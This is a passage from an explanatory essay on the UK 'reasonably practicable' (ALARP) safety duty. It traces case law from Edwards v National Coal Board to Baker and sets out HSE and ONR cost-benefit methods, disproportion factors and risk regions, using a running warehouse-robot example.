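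Edwards's widow sued the National Coal Board, which had taken over the country's coal mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* explains that an owner who had not done so could escape liability only by proving that securing the road was not reasonably practicable. The road where the accident happened was 400 yards long, and about half of it already had supports.

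The Board argued that a hidden defect could be anywhere, so the only protection was to prop or line every road in every mine, including the safe ones, which would be "an altogether impossible burden". The widow's lawyers replied that the excuse was meant for unforeseen accidents, not for a deliberate decision to save money, so the court should not hear evidence about cost. As a fallback, they argued that if the court counted the cost of securing all the mines, it also had to count all the miners whom the work would protect.

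The trial judge agreed with the Board, but the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him. All three judges accepted that cost could be an excuse, but the Board had not proved that the cost was excessive. Its officials had never considered whether to support the rest of this road, and it gave the court no evidence of what the work would have cost.

The judges differed over what the Board should have compared. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where Edwards died and saw no reason why the Board could not have supported the road's whole length. Lord Justice Tucker looked mainly at that road but was prepared to consider the Board's other obligations. He suggested that the Board might have won by showing that it had a plan to secure all its roads, that other areas had priority and that it could not have reached this one in time. Lord Justice Asquith was willing to consider either the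 single road or the mines as a whole, and found the evidence inadequate on both.

Asquith also wrote the passage in *Edwards v National Coal Board* that lawyers still quote. It says the owner must make a "computation" that weighs the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice. The owner has a defence if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, meaning that the risk is "insignificant" by comparison.

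The Board therefore lost even though the court never found that supporting the road was worth the money. It might have won on the same facts if it had estimated the cost of the work beforehand and compared it with the danger. A designer who sets a slack because the robot's behaviour looks about right is in much the same position, having made no comparison to support the decision.

### What goes on each side of the scale

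The owner has to make Asquith's computation before the accident. A court should therefore ask what the owner knew or ought to have known at the time, when nobody could tell which stretch of rock contained a fossilised tree.

Risk includes both how likely an injury is and how bad it would be, though Asquith did not always count both. A few months after *Edwards*, he and his colleagues heard the case of a mechanic, already blind in one eye, who lost the other when a chip of metal flew off a bolt. His employer had not given him goggles. They held that the employer owed him no more care than it owed anyone else, because his disability made an injury worse but no more likely. All five judges in the House of Lords rejected that reasoning in 1950. Lady Justice Smith later read severity into Asquith's phrase "quantum of risk", which makes the risk side of the scale resemble expected harm.

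The sacrifice includes capability loss. HSE's guidance for inspectors counts productivity lost as a direct result of a safety measure, such as when a new guard makes a machine less efficient. If the warehouse robots moved fewer parcels, the lost output would count toward the sacrifice, along with the price of new sensors. Any savings from the measure, perhaps from fewer damaged goods, would reduce the sacrifice.

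HSE does not consider a duty-holder's ability to pay when judging whether a sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. A struggling company must therefore do as much as a rich competitor with the same risk and the same costs. A user who sets their own slack, by contrast, can take their finances into account as they please.

The idea of disproportion came from an earlier judgment by Lord Atkin, in *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938). An engineer had removed the guard from a machine to repair it and was testing it unguarded when another worker accidentally put his hand in the moving parts. Atkin thought it was not reasonably practicable to protect the worker in some other way. The machine was exposed for only a few minutes in a part of the mine where others seldom went, so the time, trouble and expense would have been "so disproportionate" to the risk. The trial judge had thought protection was practicable,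 because "a couple of trestles or planks" would have kept people away.

Asquith added the word "gross" when he adopted Atkin's approach in *Edwards*. Atkin had not required gross disproportion, and Asquith's two colleagues did not use the word. Tucker preferred a sliding scale, on which cost matters less as the risk grows. HSE combines the two views, reading Asquith as requiring gross disproportion in every case, and Tucker as meaning that the greater the risk, the more the cost must exceed the benefit to be grossly disproportionate.

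### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the duty from mines and factories to nearly all work. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 requires them to run their business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose other people, such as visitors and neighbours, to risk.

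Breaking either duty is a crime. In most criminal trials the prosecution must prove every part of its case beyond reasonable doubt, but under section 40 of the Act, a defendant who relies on reasonable practicability has to prove it. *Regina v British Steel Plc*, a 1994 Court of Appeal case, confirms that the standard is the balance of probabilities, so the company must show it is more likely than not that it could not reasonably have done more. The court also held that a company has no defence merely because its senior managers took care to delegate the work to someone competent.

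This reversal is the main practical difference between ALARP and a test under which regulators must prove that each measure is worthwhile. The duty-holder usually knows much more than a prosecutor about its machines, what a slower process would cost and which alternatives it rejected. Poor records hurt a company under section 40, whereas they could help it if the prosecution had to prove that a precaution was reasonable.

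The drawback of reversing the burden of proof is that a court can convict a defendant who might have done everything reasonable but cannot prove it. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that the reversed burden was compatible with the presumption of innocence. The burden makes a difference only when the evidence is finely balanced or missing, as in *Edwards*, a civil case with the same burden, where missing evidence decided the outcome.

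*Reasonably practicable*, a textbook chapter, explains that the general duties of the 1974 Act create no rights in civil proceedings, so a widow in Mrs Edwards's position could not sue under them. The chapter adds that courts still use the older civil cases to interpret the phrase "reasonably practicable". A test first used to decide whether to compensate a family therefore now also helps courts decide whether a company has committed a crime.

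### How much the later cases required

The House of Lords considered another roof fall in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954). The mining company had tested the roof by tapping it but had not propped it, and it fell because of slickenside, a smooth, slippery fault in the rock. The Lords ruled for the company. Lord Reid reasoned that the danger was very rare and that props would have taken considerable trouble and expense without giving anything like complete protection. He also warned judges not to be quick to call a practicable precaution unreasonable when lives might be at stake. He asked whether taking the precaution would be unreasonable in all the circumstances and did not require gross disproportion.

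A precaution can also mean giving up the activity altogether. In 1951 the Court of Appeal heard the case of a window cleaner who fell 27 feet from a sill when the window closed on his fingers. Lord Justice Denning thought that employers who could not afford proper safeguards should not ask anyone to do such dangerous work. The House of Lords also ruled for the window cleaner, but on the narrower ground that his employers should have told him to test whether the window was loose and given him a wedge to hold it open. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a flood left an oily film on a factory floor, and the company did not have enough sawdust to cover the whole area. A man slipped and crushed his ankle. The courts did not expect the company to send the night shift home, although Lord Justice Singleton said that it would have had to close the factory for a greater danger, such as a fire.

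Both cases were claims in negligence, the general law of carelessness, so they are only a guide to the duty under the 1974 Act. But the judges faced the same question as an AI developer whose only safe option is to switch a system off. They were willing in principle to require a shutdown, but preferred to look for a less drastic precaution.

Judges have read "risk" in the 1974 Act broadly. The Science Museum case of 1993 concerned bacteria in the museum's cooling system that can cause Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia. HSE notes that the Court of Appeal held "risk" to mean the possibility of danger. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had breathed the bacteria in. But the House of Lords held in *R v Chargot* (2008) that the Act is aimed at "material risks" and does not demand absolute safety, according to The WIRH's *Baker v Quantum [2011] UKSC 17* (2020), a case summary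 from the Water Incident Research Hub.

Likelihood matters again when a company tries to prove its defence. *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990) concerned a contractor's employee who died in a fire while cleaning a paint booth at a car factory. Lord Jauncey said that a court must weigh the likelihood of a risk against the means and cost of eliminating it. The car company won because it had no reason to expect the combination of unauthorised practices that caused the fire.

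In 2011 the Court of Appeal considered foreseeability again in appeals by Tangerine, a sweet manufacturer, and Veolia, a waste company, each convicted after a worker's death. It held that the foreseeability of a danger affects both whether there was a material risk and what was reasonably practicable. The prosecution did not have to show that the company could have foreseen the particular accident, because the offence is exposing people to the risk. A company also cannot ignore the risk that its staff will be careless. Counsel's *Polyflor Ltd v Health and Safety Executive* reports that a flooring company argued that only a very foolish act could have led to an employee's broken arm. The Court of Appeal replied that a material risk is still material even if gross carelessness creates it.

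The most serious challenge to the British wording came from the European Commission, which argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" let employers escape responsibility too easily. A 1989 European directive made employers responsible for safety "in every aspect related to the work", and the Commission said it allowed an excuse only for unusual, unforeseeable or exceptional events. The European Court of Justice rejected the challenge in 2007, holding that the directive did not require employers to be liable without fault and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording breached it. Britain could keep its test, but the ruling did not establish that gross disproportion was the right way to apply it.

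### Baker and the word "gross"

Mrs Baker started work at a textile factory in Nottinghamshire in 1971, aged 15, according to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in her case. For 18 years she worked in noise of between 85 and 90 decibels, and she lost some of her hearing. An official code of practice from 1972 recommended a limit of 90 decibels. She claimed that her employer had been negligent and had broken the Factories Act 1961, which required workplaces to be safe "so far as is reasonably practicable".

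The employers won by three votes to two. *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the court's official summary, explains that the majority judged safety by the knowledge and standards of the time. An average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a proposal for a lower European limit became widely known. Such an employer then had two years to introduce protection, so it was not liable for noise below 90 decibels before 1990. The two dissenting judges thought employers should have known of the danger by 1976 and could have provided ear protection at no great cost.

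The judges in the case also disagreed about Asquith's test. In *Factory fit*, the barrister Robert O'Leary reports that the majority required the measures to be disproportionate to the risk, but held that the disproportion "need not be gross". The dissenting judges would have kept the requirement of gross disproportion. On the majority's view, the warehouse company could refuse to move from B to C by showing only that the sacrifice was disproportionate, which is easier to prove.

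Whether lower courts must follow the majority on this point is less clear. In English law, only the reasoning a court needs to reach its decision binds later courts, and its other remarks are only persuasive. The employers would probably have won whether or not the test required "gross" disproportion. In the WIRH's view, the question of reasonable practicability did not arise, because the majority had already found that the factories met the safety standard of their time. The UK Supreme Court's summary records a ruling that general knowledge and standards also count when deciding what is reasonably practicable, but it does not list the rejection of "gross" as a holding.

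The majority's remark on "gross" is probably not binding, although a lower court would hesitate to ignore three Supreme Court justices. The phrase they were interpreting also appears in the 1974 Act, so a defendant prosecuted today could cite them. HSE's guide, updated in 2023, still requires gross disproportion. A cautious company would plan to meet HSE's standard and use the majority's remark only to defend itself in court.

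*Baker* may also have weakened the incentive to investigate risks that *Edwards* created. Two of the other employers, Meridian and Pretty Polly, had understood the danger of noise below 90 decibels by the beginning of 1983, so the court held that they were potentially liable from 1985, five years before an average employer. O'Leary objects that this treats a company that investigates its risks more harshly than one that does nothing, and that employers might be wise "to keep their heads buried in the sand". In *Edwards*, the Coal Board lost because it failed to examine its road, but it had no official code to rely on. A company in a new industry would probably have none either.

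### What the courts have left open

No court has fixed the ratio at which a sacrifice becomes grossly disproportionate, or listed the factors that decide it. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what ALARP means, and that no authoritative case supports its belief that the permitted ratio should rise with the risk. Regulators have suggested their own figures, and some reformers want Parliament to define the test in statute.

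One reason for the silence may be that juries decide many of the serious cases. Hubbard's *Health & Safety Duties in Focus* describes the trial of Mr and Mrs Prest, whose gardener died when the quad bike he was using to spray weedkiller crushed him. The jury acquitted them. Juries do not give reasons, so another landowner cannot learn from the verdict which precautions would have been grossly disproportionate, or even whether the jury reached that question.

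Prosecutors still bring charges under the same words. In 2023 a jury convicted the company that ran the Moonfleet Manor Hotel of failing to ensure, so far as was reasonably practicable, that guests and visitors were not exposed to risk, according to a 2025 Court of Appeal judgment in the company's case, published by the National Archives.

The courts have not said whether a duty-holder should give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. HSE thinks it should, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. The two are equal in an ordinary calculation of expected harm.

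The judges in *Edwards* also disagreed on how much of a business to examine at once. HSE tells companies to assess risk across the whole system, then check whether a measure that is too expensive to apply everywhere would be reasonable in the most dangerous places. The warehouse company might be unable to justify slowing all its robots but still have to slow those beside the staff canteen.

The starting point can matter as much as the ratio, because HSE compares each option with the present situation. If the robots now run on A, moving to E would lose £300,000 to avoid £72,000 of harm, or about £4 for each pound of harm avoided. If they already run on D, moving to E would lose £160,000 to avoid £2,000 of harm, or £80 for each pound. A company that had already taken precautions would therefore find it much easier to justify stopping short of E than one that had taken none.

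## How regulators turn the duty into numbers

HSE's inspectors have to decide whether a company has done enough, although no court has said when a sacrifice becomes grossly disproportionate. HSE's guidance for inspectors includes a formula, money values for deaths and injuries, and a few suggested ratios. In most cases an inspector needs none of these and compares the company's precautions with the usual ones for that hazard.

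### Good practice before arithmetic

Relevant good practice means the established controls that a regulator accepts as the minimum for a known hazard. HSE thinks it probably makes most of its judgements by comparing a company's controls with relevant good practice. A company that adopts the practice still has the same legal duty, but it rarely has to work out the risks and costs itself, because whoever established the practice has already considered them.

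The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, defines "relevant good practice" in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its October 2025 guide for inspectors. A practice is "good" if it is enough to satisfy the duty, and it is "relevant" only if it fits the circumstances. Best practice goes further than the law requires, so ONR does not normally ask for it. ONR also ranks the sources of good practice by the weight a court would probably give them. Officially approved codes come first because they have a special legal status, followed by regulators' own guidance, other written standards, and finally an industry's unwritten habits.

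HSE warns that those habits can fall short of the duty even when a whole industry shares them, and that new technology can make a higher standard reasonable. The textile employers in *Baker* relied on an official noise code for years before the risk from noise below its limit became widely known.

Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a company may depart from recognised good practice only if it shows "unequivocally" that its alternative is at least as effective. For example, if a recognised standard required warehouse companies to slow their robots to walking pace near people, a company could not refuse by calculating that the lost output was worth twenty times the injuries prevented.

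Cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on both the sacrifice and the harm prevented, is for cases where good practice is missing, out of date or a poor fit, such as a combination of hazards that the standard's writers did not foresee. Even then, HSE often expects only a simple comparison, and it never accepts the analysis as the sole argument. A company also cannot use the analysis to escape another legal duty or to excuse obviously poor engineering. ONR wants the company to make its main argument in words, by explaining what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do it.

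### Three regions of risk

In the 1980s Sir Frank Layfield led a public inquiry into plans for the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should have to tolerate from nuclear power. HSE did so, and *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) later extended the approach to other industries. It divides risks into three regions according to a hypothetical person's chance of being killed in a year. That person might be someone who spends every working hour beside the most dangerous machine.

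| Region | Annual risk of death for a worker | Annual risk of death for a member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if ALARP | From 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 1 million | From 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 1 million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million |

The upper boundary, called the tolerability limit, is ten times stricter for the public, on whom others impose the risk, than for workers. ONR describes an unacceptable risk as one that even people in the most dangerous jobs, such as mining or offshore fishing, would think too high. It compares a broadly acceptable risk to crossing the road.

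How much a company has to prove depends on which region its risk falls in. For sites that could have a major accident, such as chemical plants, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* requires action on an unacceptable risk "almost irrespective of cost". In the middle region, the company must make a case specific to its site and give more detail the higher the risk is. In the lowest region, it can usually rely on relevant, up-to-date codes and good practice.

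The two regulators seem to disagree about the top region. Under HSE's guidance for major-hazard sites, an operator cannot claim that an unacceptable risk is as low as reasonably practicable. ONR treats the legal duty and the regions as separate, so an operator could meet its duty to reduce the risk by doing everything reasonably practicable and still have an unacceptable risk. It might then have to stop operating. At ageing nuclear plants, ONR expects an operator with an intolerable risk to shut down unless there is no safer alternative.

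Conversely, under ONR's separation, a risk can be broadly acceptable even though the company has ignored a cheap way to reduce it further. The company would then be breaking the law without attracting much attention from the regulator.

### The formula and its factors

HSE's checklist allows a company to reject a measure when

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

The cost is the duty-holder's sacrifice, and the benefit is the money value of the harm prevented. With a factor of 1, the duty-holder would weigh the two equally. HSE expects factors to start at 1 and rise with the risk.

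The best-known factors come from evidence that John Locke, a former head of HSE, gave at the Sizewell B inquiry. He suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, about 2 when the risk was low and about 10 when it was high. HSE's nuclear inspectors adopted these as their starting point, and its inspectors of other hazardous sites used similar rules of thumb.

These factors remain rules of thumb. HSE says it "has not formulated an algorithm" for deciding when disproportion is gross, and leaves that to be judged case by case. An inspector may look at the factor others have applied to the same hazard or in the same industry, but the company can argue that its case is different.

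Even with an agreed factor, the setting a company must choose can depend on the one it already uses. In the warehouse example, suppose the factor is 3, all the harm still consists of injuries, and the robots now run on setting A. Moving to D would lose £140,000 of task value and avoid £70,000 of harm, a ratio of 2. Moving to E would give a ratio of more than 4. HSE expects the company to choose the option with the lowest residual risk (the risk that remains afterwards) among those whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, so the company must move to D.

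If a company's robots already run on B, a move to C has a ratio of 2 and a move to D has a ratio of 4, so the company can stop at C. It then ends up with less careful robots than the first company, even though it started with more careful ones. The first company's move to D passes only because the cheap early reductions in harm bring down the average cost. The step from C to D alone costs £8 for each pound of harm avoided.

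A new installation has no present situation to start from, so HSE tells the designer to begin with an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice, and ask whether anything further is worth adding. If good practice were setting B, a new warehouse would also end up at setting C.

### An explosion at a chemical plant

HSE's checklist contains a worked example about a chemical plant that might explode. Engineers estimate the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years, so HSE takes the lifetime chance as 25 in 100,000, or 1 in 4,000. To calculate the expected harm, HSE multiplies the number of casualties of each kind by the money value of one such casualty and by the lifetime chance.

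| Casualties | Number | Value of each (2003) | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

A measure that removed the danger completely would therefore have a benefit of £9,283. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, even though the explosion would be severe, and concludes that it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

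The money values have risen since 2003. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. With that figure, the expected harm from deaths at the plant is £11,320. HSE now classifies injuries by days of absence from work, so the other rows have no exact current equivalent. If those rows keep their 2003 values, the total is about £13,900 and the most the company might have to spend is about £139,000.

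HSE attributes £1,694,000 of the £2,264,000 to the loss of life itself and £570,000 to financial costs such as lost output. Economists usually derive the value for loss of life from what people would pay to reduce a small risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £17 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £1.7 million to prevent one expected death. The figure therefore measures the value that many people place on small reductions in risk.

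HSE also estimates that the employer bears only £111,200, or about 5%, of the cost of a fatal accident, while the victim and their family bear almost all the rest. A company that counted everyone's losses instead of only its own would therefore multiply its estimate of the harm by about 20, far more than Locke's factor of 3 for workers.

HSE has been reorganising this material and now refers readers to the National Archives for its 2001 guidelines for inspectors, which it calls "previous historical guidelines". But ONR's October 2025 guide still relies on HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, so the method remains in use, at least for nuclear sites.

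### Which costs count

Besides lost output, the company may count what it spends on installing and running a safety measure, including training and extra maintenance. HSE rejects "gold plating", where a company prices the most luxurious version of a measure and then argues that the measure is too expensive.

Companies need to count lost production more carefully. If an oil company stops pumping while engineers improve a platform, it can still sell the oil later. It may therefore count the interest it loses by waiting and some extra operating costs, but not the full value of the oil. If the warehouse had to close for two days while engineers fitted new sensors, the company could count the lost trade only if the engineers could not do the work during a planned closure.

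Only the duty-holder's own costs count. If the slower robots delayed parcels, the warehouse company could include the refunds it paid, but not the inconvenience to customers who received no refund. ONR likewise does not consider national interests such as "keeping the lights on" in its regulatory decisions, because it believes it has no lawful authority to do so. A power station's owner can count the profit it loses during a shutdown, but not the public's need for electricity.

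HSE does not consider a company's ability to pay because it has to give all duty-holders "a level playing field". Otherwise, a company with little money could protect its staff less than its competitors and undercut them. ONR applies the same rule, but when an operator lacks the means to complete several safety projects at once, it sometimes accepts this as part of the "time" or "trouble" that a measure involves.

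Subtracting a measure's savings from its cost, rather than adding them to its benefits, can change whether a company must adopt the measure, because the disproportion factor applies only to the benefits. Suppose a measure costs £50,000 a year, prevents £12,000 of injuries and saves £10,000 of damaged goods. HSE would subtract the saving from the cost, so the ratio of cost to benefit would be £40,000 to £12,000, or 3.3. With a factor of 3, the company could refuse. If the damaged goods counted as a safety benefit, the ratio would be £50,000 to £22,000, or 2.3, and the company would have to go ahead.

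A measure can also create new risks. If slower robots forced staff to carry more boxes, some would hurt their backs. HSE would treat back injuries as a separate hazard that the company must also control. But if the risk to people's backs was still greater than the risk from the robots after the company had controlled both, the company should not slow the robots.

### Later years and uncertain figures

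A safety measure often costs money now and prevents harm over many years. Economists discount later costs and benefits, which means reducing their value by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. HSE's guidance uses 3.5% for costs and 1.5% for health and safety benefits. A cost of £1 million in 25 years therefore counts as about £423,000 today, while £1 million of harm prevented in the same year counts as about £689,000.

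HSE uses two discount rates because it assumes that people value their safety more as they become richer, so the money value of a prevented death rises by about 2% a year. Subtracting that growth from the usual 3.5% leaves 1.5%. Under the checklist, a company may use a rate of at most 1.5% for benefits and at least 3.5% for costs.

The chemical plant example leaves out discounting to keep the sums simple. Spreading the £9,283 benefit evenly over 25 years and discounting it at 1.5% reduces it to about £7,700. At 3.5% it would be about £6,100, so a company that applied the higher rate to everything would understate the value of safety.

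Discounting can also make delay look attractive. If an operator put off dismantling an old reactor for 25 years, the discounted cost would fall by more than half, even if the work was no easier. ONR typically rejects this saving as the sole argument for delay. HSE is also wary of any analysis that discounts over more than 50 years and concludes that a measure is unnecessary.

Estimates of accident frequency are usually less certain than the discount rate. Major explosions are rare, so engineers have few past cases from which to estimate how often they happen. HSE therefore expects a sensitivity analysis, in which the company changes one or more assumptions at a time and checks whether the conclusion still holds.

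Suppose a device that would prevent the chemical explosion costs £150,000. On HSE's original figures, that is about 16 times the benefit, which exceeds the disproportion factor of 10, so the company could refuse to buy it. But if explosions were three times as likely as the engineers thought, the benefit would be about £27,800 and the ratio would fall to 5.4. HSE notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the company has already used the most cautious value, HSE is not convinced by a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin. The company would have to justify its frequency estimate or buy the device.

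### The nuclear regulator's revisions

ONR judges nuclear sites with its Safety Assessment Principles, which turn the three regions into nine numerical targets. Most targets have two values: a Basic Safety Level, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which it is broadly acceptable. ONR expects a new facility to meet at least the Basic Safety Level. If a risk falls between the two values, the operator must show that it has considered other ways to reduce it.

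In July, ONR (2026) proposed renaming the objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels" and raising several of them. The figures below are radiation doses in millisieverts, a unit that reflects the likely damage to a person's health.

| Person and situation | Present objective | Proposed focus level |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who does not work with radiation, normal running | 0.1 a year | 0.5 a year |
| Person outside the site, normal running | 0.02 a year | 0.1 a year |
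| Person on the site, accident | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Person outside the site, accident | 0.01 | 0.1 |

ONR says it considered the doses around existing sites, modern designs and how accurately such small doses can be measured. The new levels for normal operation would still be below 1 millisievert a year. An official code expects employers to make a dose that high unlikely for staff who do not work with radiation.

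A plant that exposed its neighbours to 0.05 millisieverts a year would exceed the present objective but not the proposed focus level. The operator would still be legally required to reduce the dose if reasonably practicable. But the draft tells inspectors that they "should not seek additional safety improvements" once a plant meets the focus level, whereas ONR's 2025 guide says only that they will not usually do so. The draft would therefore change how much safety the regulator asks for without changing the law.

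ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) set a deadline of 18 September for public comments and scheduled the final version for December 2026, so the new values were still proposals at the start of that month. ONR also intends to revise them after a government expert panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

ONR has changed its approach to good practice more quickly. Early in 2026 it created a team to clear up misunderstandings about the concept, according to ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). At the end of September it published the policy *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*, partly in response to a 2025 government review of nuclear regulation. In its announcement, which the website nuclear-news reposted, ONR emphasised that good practice is a regulatory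 concept that the law does not prescribe. Inspectors may draw on sources from other countries and industries.

Most operators never use the formula. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* confirms that nuclear companies usually meet the duty by applying established good practice and standards. The duty lets companies choose their own methods, and it would become a long list of rules if inspectors treated every such standard as compulsory. But ONR does not usually accept a method that gives less protection than current good practice would.

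### How much judgement the numbers leave

Above the tolerability limit, an employer can't refuse to reduce a risk just because the formula would allow it. Suppose a worker has a 1-in-500 chance of being killed each year. At the current value of a prevented fatality, the expected harm is £4,528 a year, and with a factor of 3 the employer might have to spend about £13,600 to remove it. If the only remedy cost £20,000, the employer could refuse on the formula alone. But the risk is twice the limit for workers, so HSE would demand action anyway.

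The law could require an affordable measure even when each person's risk is at the lower boundary and so broadly acceptable, if enough people share that risk. Removing a one-in-a-million risk to one person is worth only £2.26 a year, so hardly any measure would be justified for that person alone. But if 100,000 people live with the same risk, removing it is worth about £226,000 a year.

Between the boundaries, the amount the company might have to spend depends heavily on the figures it estimates and the disproportion factor it chooses. If the true frequency of the chemical explosion could be three times higher or lower than the estimate, and the factor could be anything from 2 to 10, the maximum ranges from about £6,200 to about £278,000, a 45-fold difference. Replacing the 2003 value of a death with the current one raises the maximum by about half, so that value has much less influence than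 the engineers' estimate and the disproportion factor, even though it looks the most like an official price for safety.

HSE narrows that range by making the company defend any figure that favours doing less. Two careful inspectors could still disagree about the factor, depending on whether they gave more weight to each person's risk or to the size of the disaster. A neighbour's chance of being killed by this explosion is at most 1 in 100,000 a year, which is near the bottom of the middle region and might suggest Locke's factor of 2. But the explosion could kill 20 people at once, so HSE considers a factor of up to 10.

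The calculation is also open to argument when a plant is near the end of its life. If the chemical plant had five years left to run, the benefit of preventing an explosion would fall from £9,283 to about £1,860, and the most the company might have to spend would fall to about £18,600, although its neighbours would face the same danger each year. ONR sometimes accepts a short remaining life as a reason to spend less, but only when the closing date is irrevocable and typically no more than ten years away. Otherwise an operator could promise to close soon, avoid an expensive improvement, and then change its mind.

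Published targets can also encourage companies to stop thinking too early. The safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticise how industry uses them. A company can easily calculate that a risk falls in the middle region, call it tolerable and stop there, but the risk is tolerable only if the company has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it.

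The method still leaves more of the decision open to challenge than a tolerance picked by a designer. If the owner of the box-pushing robot allows 15% slack, an outsider can object to the percentage but has no reasoning to examine. A warehouse company that refused to move from C to D would have to show its estimate of injuries, the value it put on them, the output it expected to lose and why it chose a particular factor. An inspector who thought the company had counted too few injuries could ask for the accident records and redo the calculation.

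## Weighing costs and harms equally

Many economists would set the disproportion factor at 1 for every risk, so a company would have to adopt a safety measure only if it prevented more harm than it cost. In the warehouse, that means running the robots on setting B. Task value minus expected harm is £900,000 a year at A, £920,000 at B and £900,000 at C, and it keeps falling at the settings after C. With a factor of 3, a company already on B has to move to C, which leaves the company and its staff a combined £20,000 a year worse off.

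### What else the money could buy

Money that a company spends on one safety measure is not available for another. At HSE's current figure of £2,264,000 for a fatal injury, a factor of 10 could require a company to spend up to £22.6 million to prevent one expected death. If a factory elsewhere could prevent a death for a tenth of that sum, the same money would prevent ten deaths there. In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared 185 ways of saving lives in the United States and calculated that the country could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year for the same money by spending it where it was most effective.

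A large factor also fits badly with the way economists value a prevented death. People who would pay £17 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying have already allowed for how much they dislike the risk. With a factor of 10, an electricity company might have to spend £170 on each of them. If it recovers the money through their bills, they pay ten times what they were willing to pay for the added safety. The J-value, a method that Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids this by comparing the cost of a measure with the most that the extra life expectancy is worth to the people it protects. A result above 1 means the measure is too expensive, with no further allowance for gross disproportion.

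In the warehouse, however, the company would keep the £40,000 it saved by staying on B, and its staff would suffer the extra £20,000 of injuries. The company could pay them £20,000 in compensation and still keep £20,000, but equal weighing does not require it to do so, or to spend the savings on preventing deaths elsewhere. The case for a factor of 1 is stronger when one body controls the whole budget, as a public health service does, because that body can move money to wherever it prevents the most harm.

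### The Hand formula

The best-known legal version of equal weighing comes from *United States v Carroll Towing*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1947. Three years earlier, a tug's crew had adjusted the ropes holding a row of barges in New York Harbor. The barges broke loose, and one, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour, which the US government owned. The bargee, the employee who looked after the barge, had been ashore since the previous afternoon. If he had been aboard, he could have found the leak and called for help in time to keep the barge afloat.

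Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended. He wrote that the owner should have taken the precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability that the barge breaks away and L is the size of the loss if she does. Suppose that an unattended barge has a 1-in-500 chance each day of an accident that costs $25,000, and that a bargee would prevent it. The expected loss is $50 a day, so the owner should employ a bargee who costs $10 a day but need not employ one who costs $60. With a disproportion factor of 3, the owner might have to pay up to $150.

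Hand put no figures into his formula. He reasoned that the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and tugs were constantly moving the barges about, so an accident was likely enough that it was fair to expect the owner to keep a bargee aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss. In another case two years later, Hand conceded that courts can hardly ever measure the probability of an accident or the injury it would cause. His formula is therefore closer to a list of what a judge should consider than to a calculation.

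The legal scholar Richard Posner interpreted the formula in economic terms in *A Theory of Negligence* (1972). A company that must pay only for the accidents it could have prevented cheaply will save money by preventing them and will not waste money on preventing the rest. Economists apply the test to each extra precaution separately, so the warehouse company should move its robots from A to B but not from B to C.

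Equal weighing is easy to defend on the facts of *Carroll Towing* because the barge's owner would have paid the bargee's wages and also stood to lose the barge. An injured warehouse worker, by contrast, would not have paid for the precaution. Courts also use the formula to decide who pays after an accident, and the injured party normally has to prove that the precaution was worth taking. Under the 1974 Act, exposing people to the risk is already an offence, and the company has to prove its defence. If Parliament reduced the factor to 1 but left the burden of proof unchanged, a company with no figures to support its defence would still lose.

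### Errors in the estimates

A factor above 1 can make up for estimates of harm that are too low. Suppose the warehouse company has counted only a third of the injuries its robots will cause. On the true figures, C is better than B by £20,000 a year, but if the company weighed costs and harms equally, it would stay on B because B looks better on its own estimate. With a factor of 3 it would move to C. If its estimate was right, however, C is £20,000 a year worse than B. A factor of 10 would move the company to D, which is £90,000 a year worse than B if the estimate is right. Whether a factor above 1 is worth using depends on how often companies underestimate harm and by how much.

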